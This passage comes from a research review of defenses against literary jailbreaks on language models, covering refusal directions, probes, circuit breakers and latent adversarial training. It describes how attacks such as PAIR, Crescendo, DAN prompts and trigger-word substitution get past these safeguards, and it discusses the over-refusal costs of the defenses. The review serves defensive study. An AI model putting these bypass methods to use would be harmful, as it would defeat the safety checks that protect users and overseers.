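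This training uses two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The teacher gets the prompt and a note explaining the catch in it. The student answers without the note, and training moves its word probabilities toward the teacher's. Some of the models then received ordinary safety training on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, with no jailbreaks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak prompts.

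| Model | No added training (%) | Trick questions (%) | Safety data (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83 | 72 | 83 | 73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 82 | 64 | 74 | 53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77 | 47 | 65 | 41 |

Adding trick questions before the safety data lowered the attack success rate for all three models on all three jailbreak benchmarks, by an average of 12 points compared with plain safety data. It also raised refusals of the safe questions in XSTest by one or two points.

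The result is promising, but it doesn't show that the questions caused the improvement. The team ran each configuration only once and did not train on ordinary questions with the same teacher method. The 72,000 questions also included 681 related to safety, and the team trained no model without them. The benefit was smaller when the models received much stronger safety training afterwards. Average ASR then fell only from 17.4% to 15.1%, and it rose in two of the nine comparisons.

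Wang and colleagues also offer a theory of when such training should transfer. It divides a prompt into its meaning and its surface, meaning the wording and framing, and treats the model's internal representation as a weighted sum of the two. A jailbreak changes the surface and keeps the meaning. The average distance D that this moves the representation has an upper limit:

D ≤ ρ × [(cos α / κ) × √(E / μ) + L × sin α]

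ρ is the size of the surface change, and α is the angle between that change and the surface changes in the training data. E is the model's error in recovering the meaning of training questions. κ measures how much the surface varied in the least-covered direction, μ is a lower bound on how much the meaning varied, and L is the model's sensitivity to surface changes that training did not cover.

When α is zero, training covered the whole change and only the first term remains, so the jailbreak hardly affects a model that recovers meaning well. At 90 degrees, only the second term remains and training guarantees nothing, though the model may still refuse for some other reason. Even at 30 degrees, the part of the change outside the covered directions is half as large as the whole change. The role of κ also suggests that including only a few examples of a form is not enough, because weak variation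 in one direction loosens the limit.

This defines near and far transfer more precisely, with a small α for near transfer and a large α for far transfer. The theory can't yet predict which literary forms a defense will transfer to, because nobody has measured these quantities for them. Wang and colleagues did not measure them for their own jailbreaks either, and they describe the theory as a qualitative explanation.

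Their analysis of the models' written reasoning only partly fits the theory. Among models that also had safety training, the rate of correctly identifying the real request changed by less than two points in either direction, although it should have risen if trick questions helped a model see through misleading wording. The rate at which a safety rule stopped the model before it began planning a harmful answer rose by 14 to 16 points. The models seem to have understood the requests about as well as before and to have acted on that understanding more often.

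### Refusal data with several literary forms

A search of papers published since mid-2025 found no study that trains a model on harmful poems, scripts or game transcripts paired with refusals and then tests it on other literary forms, though one may exist elsewhere. WildJailbreak contains scripts and games, but neither was kept out of training to test whether the model would refuse harmful requests in a form it hadn't seen.

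Bisconti and colleagues used their hand-written and converted poems only as attacks. The hand-written poems include three on manipulation and three on loss of control, too few to divide between training and testing. The converted poems would be a better start for a training set, but they would need refusals and a matching set of harmless poems.

WildJailbreak's method could also provide a first test of far transfer. Its developers chose the tactics for each prompt, so they could leave every script and conversation out of training and then calculate a transfer fraction for harmful scripts.

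## What a model represents when it reads a harmful poem

The defenses described so far change the data a model trains on. A representation-level defense instead works on the model's internal activations, either by computing the training loss on them or by perturbing them during training. One that relies on an internal signal of harm can protect against a harmful poem only if the poem produces that signal.

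### How to find a direction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer adds to this vector twice. Attention first adds information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of processing each token separately. Researchers treat the vector as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers, and look for directions that correspond to something meaningful, such as harm.

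The standard method is the difference of means. Researchers run harmful and harmless requests through the model and record the activations at one layer and one token position. They subtract the harmless mean from the harmful mean, then normalize the result by dividing it by its length:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and the means were (5, 6) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The projection of a new activation onto this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful mean has a projection of 7.8 and the harmless mean 2.8, so a simple detector could flag any request whose projection is above the midpoint, 5.3. A classifier that compares a weighted sum of activations with a cutoff is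 called a linear probe.

Suppose someone rewrites a harmful request, whose activation is at (5, 6), as a poem. If this moves the activation to (9, 3), the projection is still 7.8 and the probe still detects the harm. If it moves the activation to (2, 4), the projection drops to 4.4 and the poem looks harmless to the probe. The first move is longer than the second, but it is at right angles to the harm direction, so it doesn't change the projection. A model can therefore process verse very differently from prose and still represent harm in the same way.

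Researchers can also use a direction to change a model's behavior. One way is steering, such as adding (3, 4) to the harmless mean to get the harmful mean. Another is ablation, which removes the part of each activation that lies along the direction. In the example, ablation moves both means to the same point, (0.32, −0.24).

### Separate directions for refusal and harm

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They read the activations at the chat template's tokens between the user's request and the model's reply. In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. Ablating it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones.

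Joad and colleagues later extracted one direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal and found that the directions differed, which complicates the idea of a single refusal direction. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to the directions for refusing requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

A model usually refuses the requests it recognizes as harmful, so a direction found this way could represent harm, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, these mistakes clustered by whether the request was harmful, so the harmful requests that the model answered were close to those it refused. At the last token of the whole prompt, including the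 template's closing markers, they clustered by whether the model refused. The team took the harmfulness direction from the first position and the refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

Zhao and colleagues chose these positions because models refused far less when the closing markers were missing. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' experiment on unfinished sentences, Llama 3.1 8B gave many more harmful answers without the chat template.

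Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show that the directions differ. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

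The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgment, because a direction that only promoted refusals should not produce "Certainly". The second result is weaker evidence, because the refusal direction may just promote words like "No", which would hide any change in judgment. An example in the presentation by Zhao and colleagues supports this reading. When they added the refusal direction to a request about making a bomb, the model's answer changed from "Certainly" to "No", as if the request were safe.

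On jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was generally low, but the harmfulness signal remained strong for some kinds of jailbreak. The team used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. It was 75% accurate on requests that used persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. Persuasive requests are closer to literary ones than fixed templates are, but they are still ordinary prose. The harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did, so one direction may not cover every subject a poem could be about.

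### Attention patterns in poems and prose

*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, by Sorokoletova and colleagues, is the most detailed study of how a model internally processes harmful poems. It covers only one model, Qwen3-14B.

The team first added or removed poetic devices. Changing one device changed the safety label of the answer in about 16% of cases on average. The team also tested vocabulary. Swapping in fairly neutral words had no consistent effect, but moving the harmful terms from the prose into the poems changed the outcomes. This result does not show whether the model recognizes harm when those terms are missing.

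The second part looked at attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier token. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers with 40 attention heads each, so even a short answer produces an enormous number of weights. The team reduced them to 72 numbers per prompt in four steps:

1. They recorded the attention from the first 50 tokens of the answer back to the prompt, and kept the highest value among the 40 heads at each layer.
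2. They divided the 50 tokens into early, middle and late phases.
3. They grouped the layers by similarity into four sets: the first layer, the next four, the next two, and the remaining 33.
4. They sorted the prompt's tokens into six types (figurative language, harmful instructions, scene-setting, technical terms, function words and punctuation) and averaged the attention to each type.

Three phases, four sets of layers and six token types give 72 combinations. The poems were 3.3 times as long as the prose, so averaging within each token type kept prompt length from dominating the results.

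In a three-dimensional plot of these vectors, the poems formed a compact cluster, while the prose prompts were spread out and partly overlapped it. Prompts that led to safe answers were thoroughly mixed with those that led to harmful ones. The team then trained classifiers to predict either the prompt's format or the answer's safety. The first column of figures below is for a linear probe, and the other two are for classifiers that can use more complicated patterns.

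| What the classifier predicts | Linear probe (%) | Support vector classifier (%) | Small neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem or prose | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Safe or harmful answer, prose only | 67.3 | 60.1 | 63.8 |
| Safe or harmful answer, poems only | 65.8 | 65.4 | 67.1 |

Guessing would be right about half the time for format and for the prose answers, which the team balanced for the linear probe and support vector classifier. For the poems, always guessing "safe" would be right 53% of the time. The attention patterns therefore contain almost all the information needed to identify the format, but only a little about whether a jailbreak will succeed.

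Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks do not work by preventing the model from detecting verse, and their results support this for the model they tested. The experiment cannot establish their second conclusion, that poems lead to processing largely independent of detecting harmful content, because all 2,397 prompts were harmful. Without harmless poems, the team could not train a probe to tell harmful verse from harmless verse. Their safety probes predict whether the model gives a harmful answer, which a model may do even when it detects harm.

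The 72 numbers also leave out a great deal of relevant information, and that alone may explain why the probes were right only about two-thirds of the time. The team recorded attention while the model was writing its answer, and the first 50 tokens of a refusal are usually very different from those of a harmful answer. The model's activations must contain that difference, since they produced the text.

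Attention weights also show only which tokens the model drew on, not what information it took from them or what the MLPs then did with that information. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses (2026)* proposes measuring these separately, by testing each update to the residual stream for information about harm and testing the stream before and after the update for evidence of refusal. Sorokoletova and colleagues themselves suggest that the safety signal may lie in the MLPs and the residual stream.

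The probe predicted format almost perfectly, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the poems from a few examples, so the compact cluster may reflect that model's style as much as verse in general. Attention to punctuation and function words contributed most to the prediction, so the probe may have learned little more than how lines of verse are laid out.

### Role-play and nested fiction

Studies of other jailbreaks have looked at the residual stream. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* measured how the difference between harmful and harmless requests changes there when both appear in the same role-play prompt. Its score is 1 if the difference is as strong along the same direction as it is without the role-play, and 0 if no difference remains along that direction.

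When role-play had turned a refusal into some other answer, the score in the later layers of three models was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that open the model's reply. When the model refused despite the role-play, the score at those opening tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. So the models apparently continued to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had much less influence where the answer began.

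For most of the models, the role-play prompts also lacked the system message that the plain prompts had, which could have contributed to the change. Gemma 2 9B had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 and 0.11. Adding the missing difference back at the start of the reply restored refusals, and in some settings it did so for every request. But a related edit, tested on separate requests, raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

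These prompts leave the harmful request in its original words, so they are similar to a plain request for a screenplay but quite different from a poem that replaces the telltale words with imagery. The harm signal at the request could be strong in these prompts and weak in such a poem.

Evidence on nested fiction suggests the opposite. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained probes on pairs such as a request to steal personal information and one to protect it. On Llama 2 7B, the probes were about 99% accurate from around the tenth layer onward. But they classified DeepInception's nested fiction and ReNeLLM's rewritten requests as safe at every layer. They classified PAIR's prompts as safe in the early layers but harmful by the last ones.

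These probes may have measured refusal more than harm. He and colleagues probed activations at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by whether the model refuses. When He and colleagues translated their probes' directions into words, two of the three types of probe had "Sure" at one end and "cannot" or "Sorry" at the other. A successful jailbreak avoids refusal, so it would naturally register as safe on a probe that measures refusal. But the choice of token probably doesn't explain every such result, because in *HARC (2026)* PAIR's rewrites looked less harmful than ordinary harmless prompts even at the end of the instruction.

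### Probes that learn wording

A probe can be accurate on familiar data without measuring harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary instructions. On Llama 3.1 8B, one probe was 99.5% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. It recognized only 29.0% of the requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench, although the requests in both sets are undisguised.

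To find out what the probes had learned, the team replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe trained on AdvBench correctly classified only 20.6% of these harmless requests, but 96.0% after GPT-4o reworded them. The probe had mostly learned how AdvBench phrases its requests. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, without using the model's activations, also reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar data.

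If a probe trained on prose fails on poems, the model may still represent the harm, because the probe may have learned only the phrasing of prose requests. Success on poems could also be misleading, since the probe may be detecting dark vocabulary that also appears in harmless murder ballads.

Some results are more encouraging. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams (2026)* used only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts to find a direction that separated the two kinds in 12 models and on three benchmarks absent from the training data. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics (2026)* found that projections onto a harm direction rose steadily through the middle layers for harmful prompts, and that this pattern held when the prompts were paraphrased. Neither result can be assumed to apply to literary jailbreaks, because the first study did not test adversarial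 prompts and the second tested paraphrases, which change a prompt much less than conversion to verse does. The first study also found that different ways of reading the activations gave different directions. The direction from the last token was almost perpendicular to the one from the highest values across all tokens, and removing the last-token direction left the other nearly intact.

*From Shallow to Deep (2026)* argues that an ordinary classifier confuses style with intent, and trains a probe to give the same result when only the style changes. For *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that share either a goal or a framing. In one example, a request for help cheating in online exams becomes a movie script about a character who cheats. They used these pairs to train a small module that splits a model's activations into one vector for the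 goal and another for the framing. Information about the goal and information about the framing were concentrated at different layers, which suggests that a model can represent a harmful goal separately from the script around it. But their jailbreak detector works by detecting unusual framing, so it could also flag harmless scripts. A new literary form might also require new training pairs.

### The missing test on poems

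Behavior alone cannot show whether a model recognizes the harm in a literary prompt. Bisconti and colleagues noticed that even models that refused their science-fiction tales rarely pointed out the harmful content, and suggested that these refusals might come from general caution. They left open whether models can learn to recognize harmful intent regardless of how a request is written.

The most direct test would be to project a model's activations on harmful poems onto a harmfulness direction taken from prose, but a search found no such study. Most of the materials exist, since Sorokoletova and colleagues have about 1,200 pairs of prose prompts and poems, and Qwen3-14B's weights are public. The main thing missing is a set of harmless poems with matching subjects and verse forms, which the test would need because verse might shift every poem along the direction, whatever its content.

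In the two-dimensional example, the means for harmful and harmless prose are 5 units apart along the direction. If harmful poems had an average projection of 6.8 and harmless poems 3.8, the gap would be 3, so 60% of the signal would remain. If harmless poems also averaged 6.8, the gap would be zero and none of the signal would remain, even though the harmful poems' average would still be above the prose cutoff of 5.3.

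Researchers would need to measure this gap both at the end of the poem and at the start of the reply. A large gap at the first position and a small one at the second would match the role-play results and suggest strengthening the link between recognizing harm and refusing. A small gap at both positions could mean either that the model failed to understand the poem or that it represents harm in verse along a different direction. A new probe, trained on some harmful and harmless poems and tested on others, could help distinguish these possibilities.

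Results for other changes of form suggest that refusals of poems and prose may depend on different directions. *Recoverable but Unused (2026)* tested requests in Leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers and symbols. On Llama 3.2 3B, ablating the refusal direction found in English removed 22% to 30% of refusals in English but at most 2% of those in Leetspeak. By contrast, for Arabic written in Latin letters, ablating the Arabic direction removed refusals of the requests the model had understood. If verse behaves like Leetspeak, a defense that strengthens only the direction found in prose could leave refusals of poems almost unchanged.

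## Circuit breakers

Ordinary refusal training leaves a model able to write a harmful answer once a jailbreak has got past the refusal. Circuit breakers interrupt the harmful answer as the model writes it. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) used a training method called representation rerouting, which makes a model's activations change sharply when it begins to produce harmful text. The rest of the answer then usually becomes incoherent.

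### How representation rerouting works

The method fine-tunes one copy of the model with LoRA and compares its activations with the original ones, which come from a frozen copy.

Training also needs two sets of text. The team had an uncensored model write the harmful set, which contains short harmful requests and answers to them. They discarded examples that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, the benchmark they used for testing. The retain set contains text that the model should keep processing as before, including ordinary conversations and the questions in XSTest. For Llama 3, which already refused many harmful requests, the team added examples of refusals so that the model would keep this ability.

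At each step, both copies process a batch from each set. On harmful text, the rerouting loss compares the direction of the two copies' activations at layers 10 and 20:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)), where cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Here h is the frozen copy's activation and h′ is the trained copy's activation on the same text. On the retain set, the corresponding activations are g and g′, and the loss is the distance between them:

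retain loss = ‖g − g′‖

Suppose activations had only two dimensions and h was (3, 4). Before training, h′ is also (3, 4), so the cosine and the rerouting loss are both 1. If training moves h′ to (5, 0), both fall to 0.6. At (4, −3), the new activation is perpendicular to the old one, and both are 0. At (0, −5), the cosine would be −0.8 but the loss would still be 0, so reversing the original direction doesn't reduce the loss further. For the retain set, if g is (2, 1) and g′ has drifted to (2, 1.5), the retain loss is 0.5.

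The weights on the two losses change during training. At step t of T, the total is

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

For Llama 3 8B, α was 10 and T was 150. The weights start at about 10 for rerouting and 0 for retaining, reach 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and end at 5 each. If the rerouting loss were 0.6 and the retain loss 0.5 at the halfway point, the total would be 5.75. A low weight on the retain loss does little harm at first, because the two copies start identical and so this loss begins at zero. The procedure took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

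The rerouting loss pushes harmful activations away from their original direction without specifying a new one, which explains the gibberish. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing the activations toward random targets. On Llama 3, one version failed to train, and another had an average attack success rate of 9.7% over six attacks, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. They suggested using a refusal direction as the target instead, but left this for later work.

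### Why the form of the request might not matter

A model can give much the same instructions in reply to a harmful request whether it is phrased as a poem, a diary entry or a plain question. A defense that reacts to those instructions would need no harmful poems or diaries in its training data. It would also have many chances to act, because the model computes new activations for every token of the answer. Zou and colleagues go further and argue that the representation behind a harmful answer does not depend on the attack that produced it.

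One of their experiments supports training on answers. Llama 3's refusals made it hard to activate the processes that the team wanted to disrupt, so they removed the harmful requests from some examples, leaving only the answers. Adding these answer-only examples lowered the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%.

A second experiment used the same two sets of text to train a small classifier on the activations of an unmodified model. The classifier checked each token of an answer and replaced the answer with a refusal if it detected harm. Over plain requests and four attacks, Llama 3's average ASR was 32.6% with no added defense, 6.8% with the classifier and 3.1% with circuit breakers. Much of the benefit of circuit breakers may therefore come from responding to activations throughout the answer, whether or not training has changed them. But the attacks were not designed to fool the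 classifier, and an attacker who knew about it might do better.

### Why the form might still matter

The training focuses less on answers than this argument suggests, because the team also applied the rerouting loss to the user's text. Part of the protection may therefore come from recognizing plainly worded harmful requests, and a poem that expresses the request through imagery could go unrecognized.

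The answer may also be in a literary form, and the dialogue and scene directions of a screenplay may produce different activations from a list of instructions. The harmful set covered a wide range of harms, but its description doesn't mention varying the literary form. The retain set includes a general collection of conversations, which probably contains some harmless stories and poems. Training could then preserve activations on literary text and change mainly those on harmful prose. This would resemble the link between style and harmlessness that Xiao and colleagues found after fine-tuning models on harmless poem requests.

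Protection seems to depend on how well the harmful set covers a kind of text. Zou and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama 3 on six categories of harm and tested each version on all six. Protection was strong within the training category, but elsewhere it depended largely on how similar the categories were. Broad categories such as illegal activities gave wider protection than narrow ones such as cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of category. Zou and colleagues did not run the same experiment with prose, verse and dialogue, which would directly test whether protection transfers between forms of answer.

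The wording of an answer can also affect when the circuit breakers act. The team gave Mistral the first words of an answer about making an illegal drug. The model's activations changed before it wrote anything if those words named the drug normally, but only after it started writing if hyphens separated the letters of the name. The circuit breakers still worked in this example, but a story that never names the drug might delay them further.

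### The original tests

The 2024 evaluation tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, both now old, on plain harmful requests and nine attacks that were not in the training data. Circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral, a reduction of 87%, and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3, a reduction of 90%. The researchers had used examples from HarmBench's validation set to choose the training settings, so the attacks were not completely new to them.

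Four of the attacks used personas or could include fiction:

- The manual attack used "Do Anything Now" prompts, which Luo and colleagues classify as personas.
- AutoDAN starts from prompts of this kind and uses a genetic algorithm to produce new versions.
- PAIR's repeated rewrites often use role-play or an invented situation.
- TAP-T uses similar rewrites, developed against one model and then tried on others.

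The other five attacks used optimized character strings, translation, a prewritten opening for the answer, or direct changes to the model's inputs or activations, and none used verse, screenplays or diaries.

| Attack | Mistral, original (%) | Mistral, circuit breakers (%) | Llama 3, original (%) | Llama 3, circuit breakers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 77.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
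| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| TAP-T | 85.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |

The manual and AutoDAN results for Mistral are good evidence that the defense can work against personas that were not used in training. The same results for Llama 3 are weaker evidence, because the original model already refused almost all of these prompts.

The results for PAIR are more worrying for defending against literary rewrites. Circuit breakers reduced its attack success rate by 66% on Mistral and 60% on Llama 3, the smallest relative reduction of any attack on either model. Like a literary rewrite, PAIR produces fluent text and can change the whole setting of a request. But it also adapts its prompts to the model it is attacking, which may explain its success better than style does. TAP-T produces similar rewrites without adapting them to the defended model, and circuit breakers reduced its success rate by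 80% and 88%, respectively.

### Later automated tests

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached a 100% attack success rate on both models by freely altering the vectors that represent the input. But they got the same result on three models without circuit breakers, and they call this an unrealistically strong threat for proprietary models. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, found that optimized strings of characters, which the model had not seen in training, still worked for 2.9% of 240 requests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed twelve defenses, including circuit breakers, with attacks adapted to each one.

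Results on ordinary jailbreak prompts have varied too. *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) compared circuit breakers with its own defense, which trains a model on jailbreaks that currently work against it. On the larger of two sets of requests, circuit breakers reduced the ASR of AIM, a well-known prompt that gives the model an unscrupulous persona, from 3.08% to 0.38% on Llama 3. AutoDAN's ASR fell from 18.65% to 7.50%, a much smaller relative reduction than in the original tests.

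The team also built a collection of 70,000 prompts from six jailbreak methods, including ReNeLLM's invented scenarios. On this collection, circuit breakers lowered the ASR from 21.15% to 11.15% for Llama 2, but only from 16.43% to 14.80% for Llama 3. The reduction for Llama 3 is far smaller than the original 90%. The reason is unclear because the attacks and requests were different and the study gives few details of how the team trained or obtained its circuit-breaker models. These results are averages over the whole collection, so they don't show how well the defense handled the invented scenarios.

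### Human red-teamers

Human attackers succeeded much more often than automated attacks. In the study by Li and colleagues, experienced red-teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave, conversed with a version of Llama 3 8B that had circuit breakers. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three could try the same one. Other people and GPT-4o then checked the answers. The red-teamers succeeded on 51.7% of the 240 requests, while at least one of six automated attacks succeeded on 8.3%.

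These figures don't show how much the circuit breakers helped, because the red-teamers did not attack the original Llama 3. They could also adapt their approach over several turns. Still, they succeeded less often against the circuit-breaker model than against the other three defended models in the study. One of those three was Cygnet, in which Zou and colleagues had combined circuit breakers with other methods. Cygnet had an ASR of 0% on almost every attack in the original tests, but the red-teamers succeeded against it on 70.4% of requests. Automated tests were therefore a poor guide to which model would resist people better.

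In a survey afterwards, red-teamers said that certain words seemed to trigger the gibberish and that replacing them often worked. Direct requests were almost useless. The comments about trigger words resemble the finding by Sorokoletova and colleagues that a poem's effect depends partly on whether it keeps the words that reveal the harm. If circuit breakers also depend on such words, a poem could weaken them through its vocabulary alone, even when the answer is in prose.

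The evidence on fiction is unclear. One red-teamer described a model as "surprisingly nigh-immune to fictionalization" and said it was the circuit-breaker model. However, the comment also mentions virology, which was tested separately on a model with a different defense, so it may refer to that model. The study's list of tactics includes fictional scenarios and answers in rhyme, but the red-teamers labeled each successful jailbreak with only one main tactic, so the results cannot isolate the effect of a literary form.

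### The same answer in a different context

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested circuit breakers against Crescendo, an attack that begins with innocent questions and gradually moves toward a harmful one. An automated version of the attack succeeded in 64.2% of attempts on the original Llama 3 8B and 54.2% on the same model with circuit breakers.

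Four of the ten attack goals asked for a finished piece of writing: a blog post, an email, a story and a piece of propaganda. With circuit breakers, the average ASR for these goals fell from 82% to 70%. For the other six, which asked for instructions or explanations, it fell from 51% to 39%. The reduction was about 12 points in both groups, so the defense did not do noticeably worse when the answer had to be a particular kind of text. This rough comparison could easily have missed a real difference, because there were so few goals and the two groups covered different subjects.

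The study's analysis of activations is more informative about why circuit breakers fail. The team fed the model the exact final harmful answers from five conversations in which the attack had succeeded, along with different amounts of the earlier conversation. A classifier trained on the model's activations estimated how many of each answer's tokens looked harmful. It was 99.9% accurate on new examples that each had a single question and answer.

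When a plain harmful request came before the answer, most of the answer's tokens tended to look harmful. As the team restored more of the original conversation, fewer tokens did, and restoring just one earlier exchange was often enough for a sharp drop. The model represented the same harmful answer differently depending on what came before it. This is evidence against the claim that the representation is independent of the attack, and it weakens the argument that circuit breakers work whatever form a request takes.

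The effect did not depend on having several turns, since the results were nearly the same when the team put the whole earlier conversation into a single user message. A long story or memoir might also make a harmful answer look more harmless to the model, but nobody appears to have tested this, and Crescendo conversations are ordinary prose. The analysis covers only five conversations, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that their classifier may have detected some difference other than harm.

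A search of work up to 2026 found no test of circuit breakers on harmful poems or scripts. Both the original Llama 3 8B and its circuit-breaker version are publicly available, so researchers could give the same poems to each. They would need to ask for some answers in prose and others in verse or dialogue, to separate any effect of the request's form from any effect of the answer's form. They could also feed harmful answers in each form to both models and compare the activations by cosine similarity, as the rerouting loss does. A value near 0 would mean that the circuit breakers had rerouted the activations as intended, and a value near 1 would mean that they had hardly changed the activations' direction.

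### The cost for harmless requests

Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal on 500 harmless requests that real users had sent to GPT-4. With circuit breakers, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. Scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%. Leaving refusals out of Llama 3's retain set lowered the average attack success rate from 2.5% to 0.6% but made the model less capable.

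In the *JPU* tests, the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama 3 refused rose from 3.20% to 5.56%. The increase may be larger for other harmless questions, because the original retain set included XSTest, and a model trained on that set would already have been trained on the test questions.

Better protection in long conversations may also lead models to refuse more harmless requests. *X-Boundary* (2025) describes a related method with an added loss that separates harmful activations from nearby harmless ones. On Llama 3 8B, this method and circuit breakers tied for the lowest ASR against ActorAttack, another multi-turn attack, but the average over-refusal rate was about 20% lower with the added loss.

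When circuit breakers react to a harmless request, the result can be worse than a refusal. Red-teamers reported that after one gibberish reply, the model could not recover, and they had to restart the conversation or return to an earlier point in it. A novelist writing a crime scene could lose part or all of a long session this way.

Gibberish is also harder to count than refusals. Zou and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. These checks work for ordinary answers, but experimental verse can also have high perplexity. A test on harmless poems would therefore need people, or a judge model that can evaluate poetry, to distinguish strange poems from gibberish.

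## Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) tries to make a model's refusals harder to bypass, whereas circuit breakers disrupt a harmful answer as the model writes it. During training, an adversary alters the model's activations until the model is likely to comply with a harmful request, and the developer trains the model to refuse anyway. Because the adversary changes activations rather than prompts, the developer doesn't need poems or scripts as training examples.

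### How a training step works

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, describe the contest between the two players with a single formula:

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

When the aim is to strengthen refusals, x is a harmful request and y is a refusal. The function f is the part of the model up to a chosen layer, and g is the rest. The adversary adds a perturbation δ to the activations to raise the loss L, which is high when the refusal is improbable. The developer adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss, summed over all the training requests. The bound ε limits the length of the perturbation, since a large enough change could turn the activations into noise.

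This adversary is untargeted, because it only has to make the refusal improbable. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted adversary, which also steers the model toward a particular harmful answer. If c is the refusal and r is the harmful answer, the two losses are

adversary's loss = −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

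developer's loss = −log P(c) − log(1 − P(r))

For one harmful request, a training step goes as follows:

1. The model reads the request, and the adversary adds a perturbation to the residual stream at the request's tokens. It leaves the answer's tokens alone, because the two players are working toward different answers.
2. The adversary adjusts the perturbation to lower its own loss. If the perturbation grows longer than ε, the adversary shrinks it back to that length.
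3. After several adjustments, the developer updates the model's parameters to lower the developer's loss, with the perturbation still in place.
4. The developer also trains on harmless conversations, without a perturbation, to keep the model useful.

Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.8 for the refusal and 0.1 for the harmful answer. The developer's loss is only 0.33, so the model has little to learn from this request. If the adversary changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.7, its own loss falls from 3.91 to 0.58 and the developer's rises to 2.81. The same request now produces a much larger correction. (Real answers have many tokens and far lower probabilities, but the losses work in the same way.)

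Results depend on which layers are perturbed. Casper and colleagues chose fairly early layers, such as the fourth of 32 in Llama 2 7B. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each with its own bound, because several layers usually worked better than one. Both teams chose the bound ε by trial and error.

Embedding-space adversarial training, which is closely related to LAT, perturbs token vectors before they enter the first layer. LAT perturbs activations deeper in the model, where they represent more abstract features of the text.

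### Perturbations as substitutes for rewrites

The later layers of a model receive only the activations from the earlier layers. If a poem and a perturbed plain request produced identical activations at layer 8, the later layers would process them the same way. Perturbations may be able to imitate how many changes of wording shift the activations. If so, training against perturbations would also protect against rewrites that nobody had thought of. Casper and colleagues make a similar argument about unforeseen failures in general. They expect some failures to be easier to find by searching activations than by searching the vast number of possible inputs.

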